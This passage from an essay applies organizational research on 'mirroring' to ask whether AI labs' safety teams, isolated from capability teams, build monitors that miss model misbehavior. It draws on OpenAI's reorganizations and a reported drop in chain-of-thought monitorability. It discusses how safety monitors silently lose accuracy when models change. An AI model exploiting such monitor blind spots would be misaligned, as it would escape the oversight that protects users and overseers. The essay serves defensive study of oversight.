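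Counting files that change together is better than counting function calls for studying monitors, because two files can depend on each other without either calling the other, for instance when both assume the same data format. Cataldo's earlier work had found that joint changes predicted the need for coordination better than dependencies visible in the code. *Software Dependencies, Work Dependencies, and Their Impact on Failures* (Roberts, Mockus and colleagues, 2009) notes that prior research had often traced the faults customers report to dependencies the developers had not recognized.

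### Two companies, completion times and failures

The first company, which Cataldo had already studied in the earlier papers, was young and made a data storage product. Its 114 developers worked in eight teams at three North American locations, and each of the system's 27 main components belonged to a single team. The second company made embedded software for cars and had much more settled processes. Its 380 developers worked in 37 teams across Europe and India. The records covered 39 months at the first company and 65 at the second.

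Cataldo and Herbsleb measured coordination in several ways. At both companies, they checked whether two people belonged to the same team and, as a separate measure, whether they worked at the same location. At the storage company, they could also check whether people had commented on the same task report or discussed the task in the company's chat channels. Three people who did not know the research questions read the chat logs to identify these discussions.

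In both projects, developers finished tasks faster when congruence was higher. This held for every definition of coordination, after controlling for task size, developers' experience, team workload and whether the developers worked at more than one location. Each kind of congruence had a fairly small effect by itself, but together they were the second most important factor in reducing completion time at the storage company and the third most important at the car software company, where various kinds of experience mattered more. The results are in standardized units, so they do not translate directly into days saved.

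Higher congruence was also associated with fewer failures. The researchers estimated the probability that a source file would need changing to fix a defect found after release. At the storage company, moving from the lowest to the highest observed level of same-team congruence (0.156 to 0.421) reduced this probability by 18.6 percent. At the car software company, a much larger increase, from 0.009 to 0.891, reduced it by only 7.6 percent. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because defects seldom reached finished cars and the researchers had to use defects found in late testing for that company. Still, the difference suggests that coordination matters more when the product and the processes are new. An AI lab that is still working out how to build monitors is probably more like the storage company.

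The people who needed to coordinate with each other also changed over time. In an average month, a developer at the storage company needed to coordinate with about 27 people, and about three of those links had not existed the month before. At the car software company, about five of 26 were new. At each company, more than 30 percent of the links were new in some months. Many of the new links crossed team boundaries, and some connected people whose work had not overlapped for at least three months. Same-team congruence fell significantly over the life of both projects, so the original division into teams gradually stopped matching the work. If two teams at an AI lab agreed on an interface at the start of a project, they could not assume that the agreement would still cover their dependencies a year later.

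At the storage company, 18 developers made half of the changes to the system. Their tasks needed more coordination with other teams, and over time they learned to reach the right people through the chat channels and task reports. The other developers had the same tools, but their communication through them never closely matched the coordination their work needed. Opening a channel between a safety team and a capability team may therefore not be enough if the people on it don't know whom to ask.

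The main weakness of this research is that nobody assigned teams or tasks at random. A task's difficulty may cause both the low congruence, by spreading the work across several teams, and the delay. The statistical controls reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Being on the same team also shows only that two people could easily have talked. The chat and task-report measures are better evidence of communication and pointed in the same direction, but they came from only one of the two companies.

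A single congruence score can also hide an important gap in communication. Wagstrom and Herbsleb, in *Individualized Socio-Technical Congruence*, observe that people may not understand how their own communication affects the overall score, and they propose ways to calculate congruence for individuals. If an AI lab had 95 percent of the necessary communication links and the missing 5 percent were all between the safety and capability teams, its overall score would be excellent even though the safety team was isolated.

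### Predicting failures in Windows Vista from the organization chart

The largest of these commercial projects was Microsoft's Windows Vista operating system. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) tried to predict which parts of Vista would fail after release. Their data covered 3,404 binaries (compiled files that each contain part of the program) and more than 50 million lines of code. Several thousand engineers had worked on the system.

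The researchers described each binary with eight organizational measures. Some were simple counts, such as how many engineers had edited the binary and how many of those had since left the company. Others used the management hierarchy. One measured how far down the hierarchy a single person's staff had made at least 75 percent of the edits. Another counted how many organizations within the company had made more than 10 percent of the edits each. The researchers reasoned that a binary with many editors and no clear owner would suffer from miscommunication. An older binary had 31 engineers on average, which gives 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 pairs of people who might need to talk.

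The researchers then used the eight measures in a statistical model to classify each binary as failure-prone or not, judged by its failures in the first six months after release. They split the binaries at random 50 times, each time fitting the model to two-thirds of them and testing it on the rest, and the results were consistent. They also built five models from more traditional measures. Precision is the share of the binaries flagged by a model that were failure-prone, and recall is the share of the failure-prone binaries that it flagged.

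| Measures used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount and frequency of code changes | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Code complexity | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between binaries | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of code that tests covered | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

The organizational model was the best on both counts. Information about who had edited a binary predicted its failures better than information about its dependencies or the bugs already found in it. But this supports the mirroring hypothesis less than it first appears to, because none of the eight measures records whether anyone communicated. Engineers may have talked every day despite working in distant parts of the hierarchy, or never talked despite having the same manager.

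One of the eight measures, how often engineers edited the binary, is also hardly organizational. The code-change model includes the same measure among its three, which may explain some of the organizational model's success. Nagappan and colleagues tested each set of traditional measures separately, so the table does not show that the organizational measures would beat all the others combined. Causation could also run the other way, since engineers from many parts of the company may come to fix a binary that is already troublesome.

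### Distance and communication

A second study of Vista, *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2009), compared post-release failures in components built across several locations with failures in components built at one. It found little difference. If distance were a good proxy for lack of communication, this would count against the idea that missing communication causes defects.

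Earlier research at the telecommunications company Lucent had made distance look much more harmful. Herbsleb and Mockus, in *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development*, found that tasks split across locations took about two and a half times as long as similar tasks at one location. Herbsleb and Grinter, in *Splitting the Organization and Integrating the Code*, followed a project across several locations and found that the hardest part was integration, when separately built components have to work together. According to Nagappan and colleagues' summary, the main barriers Herbsleb and Grinter observed between teams in Germany and the UK included a lack of unplanned contact, difficulty finding the right person to ask and a lack of trust.

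These results can be reconciled because the Lucent task study measured delay and the second Vista study measured failures, and a company can avoid failures by spending more time on coordination. Distance may also matter mainly because of other things that accompany it. In *Building a Socio-Technical Theory of Coordination*, Herbsleb explains that distributed tasks at Lucent involved more people than comparable tasks at one location, and that the number of people strongly predicted delay, while distance was not directly associated with it.

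Together, the two Vista studies suggest that how responsibility for a component is divided among engineers matters more than where they sit. If this carries over to AI labs, moving the safety team into the capability team's building would help less than making someone responsible for both the model and its monitor. This is tentative because neither study measured communication directly and both concern the same product.

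### Twenty-five projects in which congruence made no difference

The strongest evidence against a link between congruence and quality is *In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence*, the 2021 study of open-source software. It covers 25 large projects, including the data-processing system Spark and the version control system Subversion, and draws on hundreds of years of combined project history. Each project had from 25 to more than 1,300 code contributors.

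The researchers counted how often, in each project over time, two developers worked on the same file or on two related files and also communicated with each other. They reconstructed communication from mailing lists and issue discussions. They then tested whether this count was related to the number of bugs or to churn, which is the amount of code that developers rewrite. They also tested whether congruence predicted later quality, and whether quality predicted later congruence.

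The researchers found no relationship in any of these tests. Any effect there was was orders of magnitude smaller than those of other factors, and they concluded that companies would gain little by trying to increase congruence. These findings seriously challenge the results from the storage and car software companies. The study covers far more projects, and it used statistical techniques similar to those of the earlier work so that the results would be comparable.

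Amrit, van Hillegersberg and Kumar (2012), in *Identifying Coordination Problems in Software Development*, review several earlier studies and conclude that the effect of congruence depends on the setting. In one of these studies, Kwan and colleagues found little relationship between congruence and whether most software builds succeeded, possibly because the developers coordinated by means other than direct communication. The review also describes *The Impact of Misalignment of Organizational Structure and Product Architecture on Quality*, a study of vehicle development at a major car manufacturer, in which greater misalignment between product and organization went with more incident reports. That study used warranty repairs to measure quality.

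Open-source contributors have access to one another's code, which could explain much of the null result. *Coordination without discussion?* proposes that open-source developers coordinate through the traces their work leaves in shared files. If this is right, the 2021 study shows that people can coordinate without talking when they have such access, but we can infer little from it about an isolated safety team that lacks this access.

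The null result also concerns bugs and churn, not completion times, so it does not contradict the finding that developers finish tasks faster when congruence is high. An average across thousands of files would also reveal little about rare, expensive failures. If researchers had analyzed the PW4098 in this way, the two interfaces behind the major setbacks would have been two data points among 569, and most of the other gaps would have looked harmless.

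But these points do not show that unmirrored systems generally perform badly. Most missing conversations on the engine caused no major problem, congruence had modest effects at the two software companies, and it had no detectable effect on quality in the open-source projects. The evidence supports the narrower claim that when builders of connected parts do not talk, the dependency often remains and sometimes shows up later as a delay or a defect. The risk is greatest when the dependency is strong, nobody has recognized it and the builders cannot see each other's work.

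### Applying the pattern to a safety monitor

If a change to a model makes a monitor less accurate and the safety team finds out late, the delay is the time the team spends diagnosing and repairing the monitor. The defect is the harmful behavior the monitor misses until the repair.

To confirm the prediction, the evidence would have to show that a particular change made the monitor less accurate and that the safety team did not know about the change or its likely effect. An inaccurate monitor alone would not be enough, because detecting misbehavior is difficult even for teams that talk constantly. If both teams knew about the risk and accepted it, that would suggest a problem of priorities instead. If a safety team had no contact with the capability team but kept its monitor accurate by reading that team's training code and records, that would be evidence that access can replace communication,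 as it may in open-source projects.

The timing of the discovery matters as much for a monitor as it did for the engine, and a monitor may fail without any visible sign. A safety team that has no way to communicate with the capability team would therefore need its own version of a test engine, such as a set of known examples of misbehavior to run through the monitor whenever a new version of the model appears.

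## How often mirroring held across 142 studies, and when it failed

Single cases such as the jet engine and Windows Vista cannot show how common mirroring is. In their 2016 review, Colfer and Baldwin found that organizational ties usually match technical dependencies in firms but usually do not in open collaborative projects. They also found many firms that did well without a close match. These exceptions matter more for an AI lab than the overall average does, because many involve new or quickly changing technology.

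### How the review found and classified studies

In 2009 Colfer and Baldwin searched 19 journals and a large index of computing literature for terms such as "modularity" and "product architecture" combined with terms such as "division of labor". They also followed up references and added studies they already knew. They kept a study only if it had enough evidence to compare technical dependencies with organizational ties, which left 103. A second search in 2015 added 39 more. The largest groups were software, with 39 studies, and the car industry, with 19.

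Of the 142 studies, 68 tested the descriptive claim that ties and dependencies occur in the same places. Colfer and Baldwin classified each of these by whether the correlation was high, partial or absent:

| Type of study | Mirrored | Partially mirrored | Unmirrored | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industries | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Within one firm | 12 | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| Buyers and suppliers | 13 | 1 | 3 | 17 |
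| Management of knowledge | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Alliances and consortia | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| **All firms and industries** | **35 (70%)** | **11 (22%)** | **4 (8%)** | **50** |
| **Open collaborative projects** | **5 (28%)** | **3 (17%)** | **10 (56%)** | **18** |

The 16 studies within a single firm are the closest to two teams at an AI lab, and 12 of them found mirroring. Most of the other rows concern boundaries between firms. In all seven industry studies, for example, a more modular design appeared and the industry then split into specialized companies.

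The 70 percent is a share of studies, not of dependencies. A study could find a high correlation between ties and dependencies even when many dependencies had no matching tie, as with the jet engine. The figure therefore does not give the probability that any particular pair of teams will talk.

The other 74 studies tested the normative claim that mirrored systems perform well and unmirrored ones badly. The 64 that concerned firms produced these findings:

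| | Performed well | Performed poorly |
|---|---|---|
| **Mirrored** | 21 | 6 |
| **Partially mirrored** | 20 | 0 |
| **Unmirrored** | 13 | 10 |

The entries add up to 70, apparently because a few studies reported both a success and a failure. Thirty-one support the normative claim, because they describe mirrored organizations that did well or unmirrored ones that did poorly. Nineteen contradict it, and the other 20 concern partial mirroring.

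### Why the counts are not success rates

Colfer and Baldwin point out that successes outnumber failures by 48 to 16 in their normative studies, probably because management scholars look for best practices and so choose successful firms. The table would look the same if another 40 firms had tried partial mirroring and failed without anyone studying them, so it doesn't show that partial mirroring always works.

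The search may also have favored studies that found mirroring, because its main terms came from research on modularity, where many scholars already expected products and organizations to match. Colfer and Baldwin acknowledge that their classifications were subjective, and each study counts once regardless of size or quality. The review includes only 16 descriptive studies within firms, so reclassifying two would change the share that found mirroring by more than 12 percentage points. The review is better evidence that each pattern exists than of how often it occurs.

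### Separating teams before anyone understands the dependencies

All ten findings of poor performance in unmirrored firms involved premature modularization. This happens when managers separate teams to match a supposedly modular design before anyone understands the hidden dependencies between its parts.

Chrysler, for example, hired a supplier to develop windshield wipers for the Jeep Cherokee and gave it explicit interface specifications. The supplier misunderstood some of them, and the design failed. On the second attempt, the two companies' engineers met in person and talked by phone daily, and the design succeeded. The companies and the product were the same both times, so this comes close to testing the effect of communication alone, although the engineers could also learn from the first failure.

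Ford tried something similar with an entire car around 2000, when a task force divided the vehicle into 19 modules, as MacDuffie (2013) describes in *Modularity-as-Property, Modularization-as-Process, and 'Modularity'-as-Frame*. Senior executives were thinking of the computer industry, where specialized suppliers improve their own components with little coordination. But the task force defined each module as a group of parts that sat close together and were easy to install as a unit. Functions such as the electrical system ran through several modules, so the boundaries suited the assembly line better than independent design.

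Visteon, a supplier that had until recently been part of Ford, designed a new instrument panel under this scheme. Its engineers expected to cut the panel's weight by 44 percent and its cost by 20 percent, and they resented Ford's close monitoring of their work. The panel passed its initial tests but failed every test under extreme conditions. Its flat wiring could not withstand the heat and vibration, and the windshield got in the way of the hinged top meant to give access to the electronics. MacDuffie suggests that earlier and more frequent contact between the two groups of engineers might have exposed these problems before Visteon finished the design.

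One Ford project team planned to use all 19 modules but ended up using none. This was partly due to a lack of communication, but the team also rejected modules because of their cost, the layout of the assembly plant and a shortage of capable suppliers.

Premature modularization supports the normative claim only if we compare the organization with the product's true dependencies. Ford's plan would have looked mirrored if compared with the official list of modules. Researchers often discover the true dependencies through a failure, which creates a risk of circular reasoning. They can call a modular organization mirrored if it succeeds and say it overlooked a dependency if it fails. For a fair test, researchers would have to identify the dependencies before anyone knew how well the product worked.

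A text-only monitor raises the same difficulty. The separation counts as mirrored if text is the monitor's only dependency, and as premature if it has others.

### The mirroring trap

A close match between an organization and its product can also hurt the organization. In five studies in the review, firms fell into what Colfer and Baldwin call the mirroring trap. They had organized themselves around an existing design and could not respond to a new one that connected the parts differently.

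*Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) is the classic account. It studied makers of photolithographic aligners, machines that hold a patterned mask over a silicon wafer and shine light through it to print a computer chip's layout. In the earliest commercial type, the contact aligner, the mask touched the wafer and could damage it. The proximity aligner avoided this by leaving a small gap between them.

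By 1973 Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for contact aligners. Its machines had a mechanism that separated the mask from the wafer while the operator lined them up. The mechanism did not need to be precise, because the two surfaces touched again before the light came on. But in a proximity aligner, it had to hold the mask at exactly the right distance from the wafer, and perfectly parallel to it, during the exposure. Its accuracy now depended heavily on how it fitted with the rest of the machine.

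Kasper treated the proximity aligner as a minor variation on the contact aligner and only slightly modified the old mechanism. When customers reported poor alignment, the company blamed errors in wafer processing, which it believed had caused most such problems with contact aligners. When Canon introduced a much better proximity aligner, a Kasper team examined it and concluded that it was a copy of Kasper's. The team had used criteria developed for contact aligners, so it overlooked Canon's redesigned gap mechanism. Kasper left the industry in 1981. By 1986, Canon had made 67 percent of all proximity aligner sales and Kasper 8 percent.

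Henderson and Clark attribute such failures to how organizations store knowledge about the way parts interact. In a company that makes room fans, the motor and blade designers might meet every week because the motor affects the blade. Nobody has to keep working out why they meet. If the design changes, they will keep meeting but may discuss the wrong things. Engineers also learn which information they can safely ignore, and may keep ignoring it after it becomes important.

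GCA, a later market leader, organized its engineers by component, and the communication channels between departments followed the structure of its first-generation machine. Its competitor Nikon then changed how the optical system worked with the rest of the aligner. GCA's engineers could improve individual components, but few were responsible for understanding how the components interacted, and GCA lost its lead.

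The industry went through four such changes of design, and each time the leading firm failed to make the transition. But Henderson and Clark chose the industry partly because it contained examples of the effect they wanted to study, and they relied heavily on interviews, many about events a decade or more in the past. Kasper also had other problems, including manufacturing difficulties and several rapid changes of top management.

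Because of the trap, regular contact between a safety team and a capability team may not be enough. The teams could keep discussing an older model's dependencies after a new training method had created different ones. A safety team might also attribute a monitor's failures to a familiar cause, as Kasper did, and overlook a change in the model.

### Knowing about more than one builds

Partial mirroring is a way to avoid both premature modularization and the trap. The idea came from research by Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt on industries such as aircraft engines, which found that a firm responsible for a complex product could leave much of the work to suppliers but still needed expertise in the suppliers' fields. Such firms, they wrote, "know more than they make". The division of tasks still followed the modules, but the firm also understood its suppliers' work, so it had a better chance of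 noticing when a change in one component would affect another.

Hyundai's approach to car modules also involved overlapping knowledge. Hyundai started at about the same time as Ford but with only three modules, which it assigned to a separate company called Mobis. Between 30 and 40 percent of Mobis's engineers had come from Hyundai and knew how to design cars. Most of the others came from component makers. Engineers from the two companies met frequently to deal with noise or vibration that crossed module boundaries. MacDuffie found that the modules improved as the companies worked together more closely, the opposite of what Ford's executives had expected from modular design.

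Hyundai had other advantages. Mobis had a guaranteed customer and a profitable spare parts business that paid for research, while Visteon had to persuade cautious project teams at Ford to take a risk. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the difference came from shared knowledge.

At an AI lab, partial mirroring could mean that some members of the safety team understand the training process in detail without training the model themselves. Learning the process takes time away from building monitors, and Colfer and Baldwin accept that partial mirroring takes more resources than strict mirroring. Its main benefit is a better chance of finding latent dependencies, so it is most useful when there are likely to be many.

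### Breaking the mirror on purpose

Some organizations choose to depart from mirroring, for example by creating a modular product inside a closely connected firm. Black & Decker did this with its power tools, designing standard components that it could combine into many different products. In another case, a software team feared a license dispute and redesigned its program to isolate the code in question. The review found four such successes within firms, including Netscape's redesign of Mozilla.

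All four conflict with a strict reading of Conway's law and suggest that separate parts don't have to come from separate teams. Black & Decker's modular design required intense collaboration between several departments, because people had to find the dependencies before they could remove them or turn them into standards. By the same reasoning, a lab that wants a monitor to keep working when the model changes may need its safety and capability teams to talk more, at least while they design the interface.

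Conversely, a firm can build a tightly connected product with another firm. The partners often rely on a relational contract, an understanding that both sides keep because they value their future relationship, even where a court could not enforce it. Apple, for example, committed to buying parts from the manufacturer SCI for three years. The contract also had unenforceable sections on how the two companies would assess each other's innovations, which helped them learn whether they could work together in good faith.

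Goodwill alone was not enough. The successful partners in the review also had a goal they could reach only together and ways to share technical information. A lab's safety and capability teams share an employer, but they may not share a goal if the lab rewards one for catching misbehavior and the other for improving performance.

### Coordinating through something everyone can see

Open collaborative projects, most of which produce software, are the largest exception to the descriptive claim. Colfer and Baldwin found no mirroring in 10 of 18 studies of these projects. One explanation is that people can coordinate through the product itself. A contributor reads the current code, submits a change and sees the result. The next contributor responds to the new code and may never speak to the first. Researchers call this stigmergy, a term they also use for the way social insects coordinate.

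In some programming contests, for example, competitors can see, copy and modify one another's entries. The researcher Ned Gulley found that contestants made rapid changes to each other's work, and that the winning program contained contributions from dozens of people. Their code was highly interdependent even though they were rivals with no reason to hold meetings.

This kind of coordination works only when people can understand the shared object, change it easily, test the result quickly and undo harmful changes. Each person must also be able to choose a sensible next step without knowing what the others plan to do. The evidence for stigmergy is strongest for small contributions, while core developers, who look after a project's most connected parts, tend to communicate often.

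The ten unmirrored studies therefore do not all show that people can manage without talking. Five describe temporary groups that worked together in short bursts, and some of these groups communicated intensively. Contributors to the GNU software project, for instance, used mailing lists and instant messages, often in real time. Four others found core developers working across many modules, and Colfer and Baldwin considered the tenth study flawed.

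*In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence* compared the real networks of developers and files in open-source projects with randomly rearranged versions. The patterns of communication and shared work almost always differed from what chance would produce, so communication in these projects had a definite structure, even though it made no measurable difference to quality.

To coordinate in this way, a safety team would need to see the capability team's training code and records, and also be able to predict how a change would affect the monitor.

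### Where the hypothesis predicts best and worst

*Beyond the "Mirroring" Hypothesis* (Cabigiosu and Camuffo, 2012) looked for the conditions under which mirroring holds by examining 100 components and supply relationships at three air conditioning companies. As the hypothesis predicts, the companies shared less information with suppliers of loosely coupled components, provided that the component's design was stable. The amount of information shared directly affected how well the supply relationship performed, while the component's modularity did not. Information sharing made less difference to performance for more modular components, which suggests that a good interface can replace some communication.

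Leo (2019), in *Toward a Contingent Model of Mirroring Between Product and Organization*, argues that even with an interface between components, an organization must know how they interact before it can benefit from a modular design. Leo advises managers to keep their organizations more integrated when their industry is innovating significantly or customers demand high performance or reliability.

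Leo (2022), in *Breaking Mirror for the Customers*, tested the point about customers with data from 173 companies that build computer systems. All of them used the same standard architecture, so they could have assembled their products from parts available on the open market. Those whose customers demanded more performance or reliability were less likely to rely on such parts. Leo argues that this is because engineers have to adjust components to one another and find unintended interactions between them, even when the interfaces are standard. The study measured purchasing decisions, not communication, so it supports this explanation only indirectly. If the explanation is right, safety monitors are poorly suited to strict separation, because missed misbehavior can cause serious harm.

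Organizations may be slow to follow a change in technology. Alochet, MacDuffie and Midler (2023), in *Mirroring in production?*, studied 19 carmakers and found that the more modular design of electric cars had not led to a matching change in how companies built them. Established carmakers assembled electric cars alongside conventional ones, and new companies used essentially the same production process. Carmakers also made the main electric systems themselves or with partners rather than outsourcing them.

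Yet Chen, Chowdhury and Donada, in *Mirroring hypothesis and integrality*, found support for mirroring at Tesla, whose cars were tightly integrated and which did much of the work itself. One study treats electric cars as modular and the other treats Tesla's as integrated, so whether researchers find mirroring depends partly on how they describe the product.

The hypothesis predicts best for physical products made by conventional firms, when the technology changes slowly and people understand the dependencies. Engineers then know whom they need to talk to, and their ties have time to adjust. *On the Role of Incentives in Evolutionary Approaches to Organizational Design* (2021) identifies a crucial assumption behind this, that everyone has access to the dependency structure.

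The hypothesis is least accurate when technology changes quickly and is poorly understood. Organizational ties may then match only the technical dependencies that people know about, or those of an earlier design. Strict mirroring can also do harm under these conditions, because it can lead managers to separate teams too early or overlook a new design. Large AI models change quickly and their developers understand them only partly, so the high rate of mirroring in firms is a weak guide to what will happen between a safety team and a capability team.

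## What is known about communication between safety and capability teams at AI labs

Asking whether isolated teams build isolated monitors assumes that a lab's safety and capability teams do not communicate. Public accounts show that labs have separate safety teams, but not that those teams lack a channel to the people who train the models. Some accounts of OpenAI suggest that its safety teams do have one.

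Safety and capability teams can have different names and managers and still talk every day, and two people on the same team may hardly talk at all. No lab has published data on who talks to whom, so outsiders can't build a matrix of ties like the one Sosa and colleagues made for the jet engine. They rely instead on reporting lines, mostly from news reports, and on a few accounts of what particular people worked on. Most of this evidence concerns OpenAI.

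### OpenAI's reorganizations

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who was already head of alignment and a vice president of research, Zeff reported in *Wired*. Her title became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left the company, and Saachi Jain took over in the interim. Glaese reports to the chief research officer, Mark Chen, according to AI Datum Point's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, so safety and research now share a chain of command.

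In a memo to staff, Chen gave coordination as the reason for the merger. OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them sooner, and as a result, Chen wrote, "we have bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before." This suggests that ties existed but were not keeping up with the work. Chen did not say which teams had trouble coordinating, and an executive announcing a merger has an incentive to describe a problem that the merger would solve.

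OpenAI had already reorganized its safety work several times. *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, an article on the technology news site The Next Web, gives dates for most of the earlier changes. The newsletter Obsolete also reported the end of the AGI Readiness team.

| Date | Change at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Announces the Superalignment team and promises it 20 percent of the company's computing power |
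| May 2024 | Dissolves Superalignment after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, leave |
| September 2024 | Creates the Mission Alignment team |
| October 2024 | Disbands the AGI Readiness team as its leader, Miles Brundage, resigns |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment's end becomes public; its members move to other teams |
| July 2026 | Places the safety teams under Glaese |
| End of July 2026 | Divides work on catastrophic risks by subject |

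The last change is disputed. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team. OpenAI replied on August 18 that the team still existed, with separate leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Neither side disputes that senior staff now handle these risks separately.

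These changes are weaker evidence about communication than the headlines suggest. TNW calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, but according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team had seven employees and its job was to promote the company's mission. Nothing in these reports suggests that it built monitors. Dissolving a team can also create ties between other teams, because its members take their knowledge and contacts with them. The Hyundai engineers who moved to the parts company Mobis brought a similar benefit.

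Ties are more certain to disappear when people leave the company. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists several departures from the safety and alignment teams that summer and cites a *Wired* report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models went through a messy reorganization. After so many changes, someone on the capability team who is willing to warn the safety team about a new training method might not know whom to tell.

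### Signs of a working channel

According to TNW, Heidecke's responsibilities included rule-based reward systems, which score a model's answers against written rules during training. If the safety organization helped decide which answers to reward in training, it helped build the model, and the people who trained the model were not fully separate from the people who monitored it.

*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* is a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the fall of 2026. It says that Tomek Korbak worked to find the root cause of a drop in chain-of-thought monitorability in the company's Astra-class models. That would have been very hard without information about how OpenAI had trained the models. The letter also says that Mikita Balesni discussed commitments to preserve monitorability with board members and senior executives. All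 three say that until the dismissals, employees could raise safety concerns and disagree openly.

This account gives one side of an employment dispute, and the writers were defending their own conduct. But if the company had shut them out of its technical work, they would have had good reason to complain about it after they were dismissed, so their description of open communication is fairly credible.

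Korbak was looking for the cause of a drop that had already happened. To protect a monitor, however, the safety team needs to hear about a change before training begins, and the three researchers do not say in their letter whether anyone consulted them that early. The researchers also fear that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. If they are right, the reporting lines and chat channels could all remain in place while people use them less.

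Public accounts are equally vague about who reviews a training run or a release. The letter is addressed to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it was consolidating safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. In August 2026 the company slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached a critical threshold, but according to TNW, it did not say who made the decision. None of these accounts identifies anyone responsible for checking whether a planned change to training will make a monitor worse.

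### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team before resigning in February 2026 (Future Humanism, 2026). The team's name shows that it was distinct, but not how much its members talked to the people training Claude, Anthropic's model.

The labs' technical work is better evidence of whether these teams communicate. Google DeepMind has published work on activation probes for Gemini, its main model. Gemini's weights are not public, so someone inside the company must have given the people who built the probes access to the model's activations. This makes a complete lack of communication unlikely, although an engineer can grant access once and never speak to the safety team again. Joint authorship is weaker evidence, because the labs' papers usually list an author's company but not their team.

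### Should the safety team be separate?

People disagree over whether these reorganizations should put safety teams inside or outside the research organization. Chen argues that embedding gives safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. TNW makes a similar argument about risk assessment, saying that a central team's warnings can end up filed but not acted on because the people writing the assessments are not those closest to the models.

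In Hyperdimensional's *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'*, published just after OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, Dean Ball argued that a separate safety team tends to become an internal watchdog. In his view, engineers then see the team as an opponent and discount its warnings, and the team loses sight of how the whole system works. Ball also pointed out that safety and capability research overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to guide training, was developed as a safety technique and helped make ChatGPT a successful product. By Ball's account, Meta and Google DeepMind had already moved safety staff into research or engineering teams. He still considered some central oversight essential.

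One of Ball's readers replied that Superalignment had always been a research project on how to align and interpret powerful models, not a watchdog. It was much like Anthropic's interpretability team, which worked separately from the core Claude team. Such a group may need distance from product deadlines more than it needs daily contact with engineers.

The main argument for a separate safety team is that it would have more authority. TNW cites unnamed critics who say that a safety team inside the research organization has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. Another argument is that a separate team would make accountability clearer, because regulators, reporters and staff could point to a named team responsible for declaring a model too dangerous. Jan Leike's complaint on leaving OpenAI, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products," was about priorities,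 and a company could have that problem whether or not its safety team is separate.

The mirroring hypothesis bears on the argument about knowledge but adds little on authority. Ball's best-known examples, the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, show the difference. Before both disasters, safety staff had raised the relevant problems and the information had reached people who could have acted on it, but the organization ignored it. A safety team that communicated perfectly with the capability team could fail in the same way if nobody had to respond to its warnings.

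### How data scientists and software engineers work together

No study covers AI labs, so the closest systematic evidence comes from companies that build machine learning into ordinary products. For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, Nahar, Zhou and colleagues (2021) interviewed 45 practitioners at 28 organizations about how the data scientists who train a model work with the engineers who build a product around it. They compared the answers with earlier research and showed a draft to the interviewees, ten of whom responded and broadly agreed with it.

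Thirteen of the organizations developed the model first. Where separate teams built the model and the product, the product team typically joined later, had little negotiating power, and had to work with whatever the model could do. A safety team that receives a finished model and must build a monitor for it is in a similar position. Model teams rarely received requirements beyond accuracy and data security. If labs work similarly, a capability team will not treat monitorability as a goal unless somebody asks for it.

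Data scientists often worked in isolation and engaged seriously with others only when it was time to combine the parts. At one company, the model and product teams had made different assumptions about the model's inputs and discovered this late, after a lot of back and forth. The same kind of latent dependency damaged the jet engine's test hardware. The isolation occurred in every type of organization, including small teams that shared all the work. In one eight-person team, the only data scientist felt somewhat isolated. Merging a safety team into a research team would therefore not guarantee that members of the merged team know what the others are doing.

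The most common disputes were about training data. Other teams changed data sources without announcing it, and the model teams had relied on assumptions about the data that they never checked. Few organizations had a way to notice, because only 11 of the 28 collected any data on how their products performed in use, and most did no monitoring or testing after release. This performance data belonged to the product or operations team, and the model team could not always see it. Product teams did not always know enough data science to give the model team useful feedback.

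These failures closely match what the mirroring hypothesis would predict for an isolated safety team, but the study has serious limits as evidence about AI labs. Nahar and colleagues deliberately recruited mostly outside large technology companies, which made up only six of their 28 organizations. They found that large companies had clearer responsibilities and were the most likely to collect performance data. Most of the interviewees built models, and at several organizations the researchers interviewed only one person. The monitoring they discuss mainly checks whether a model is still accurate, rather than looking for misbehavior. The study shows how collaboration between people who train models and people who depend on them can break down, but not how often this happens at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

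### When a model writes most of the code

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026. This matters for the mirroring hypothesis because Colfer and Baldwin explain mirroring by the limits of human attention. A coding agent, a model that writes and edits programs largely by itself, can read a lot of code quickly without needing a meeting.

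A safety team could use agents to search the capability team's code for changes that might affect a monitor. It would then rely less on talking to the capability team and more on access to the code, as seems to happen in open-source projects. But agents also let the capability team make changes faster, which adds to the problem of pace that Chen described. Agents also need access to the training code to find these changes, just as people do. Anthropic's figure measures who writes the code, but it doesn't cover who decides what to train or whom to tell.

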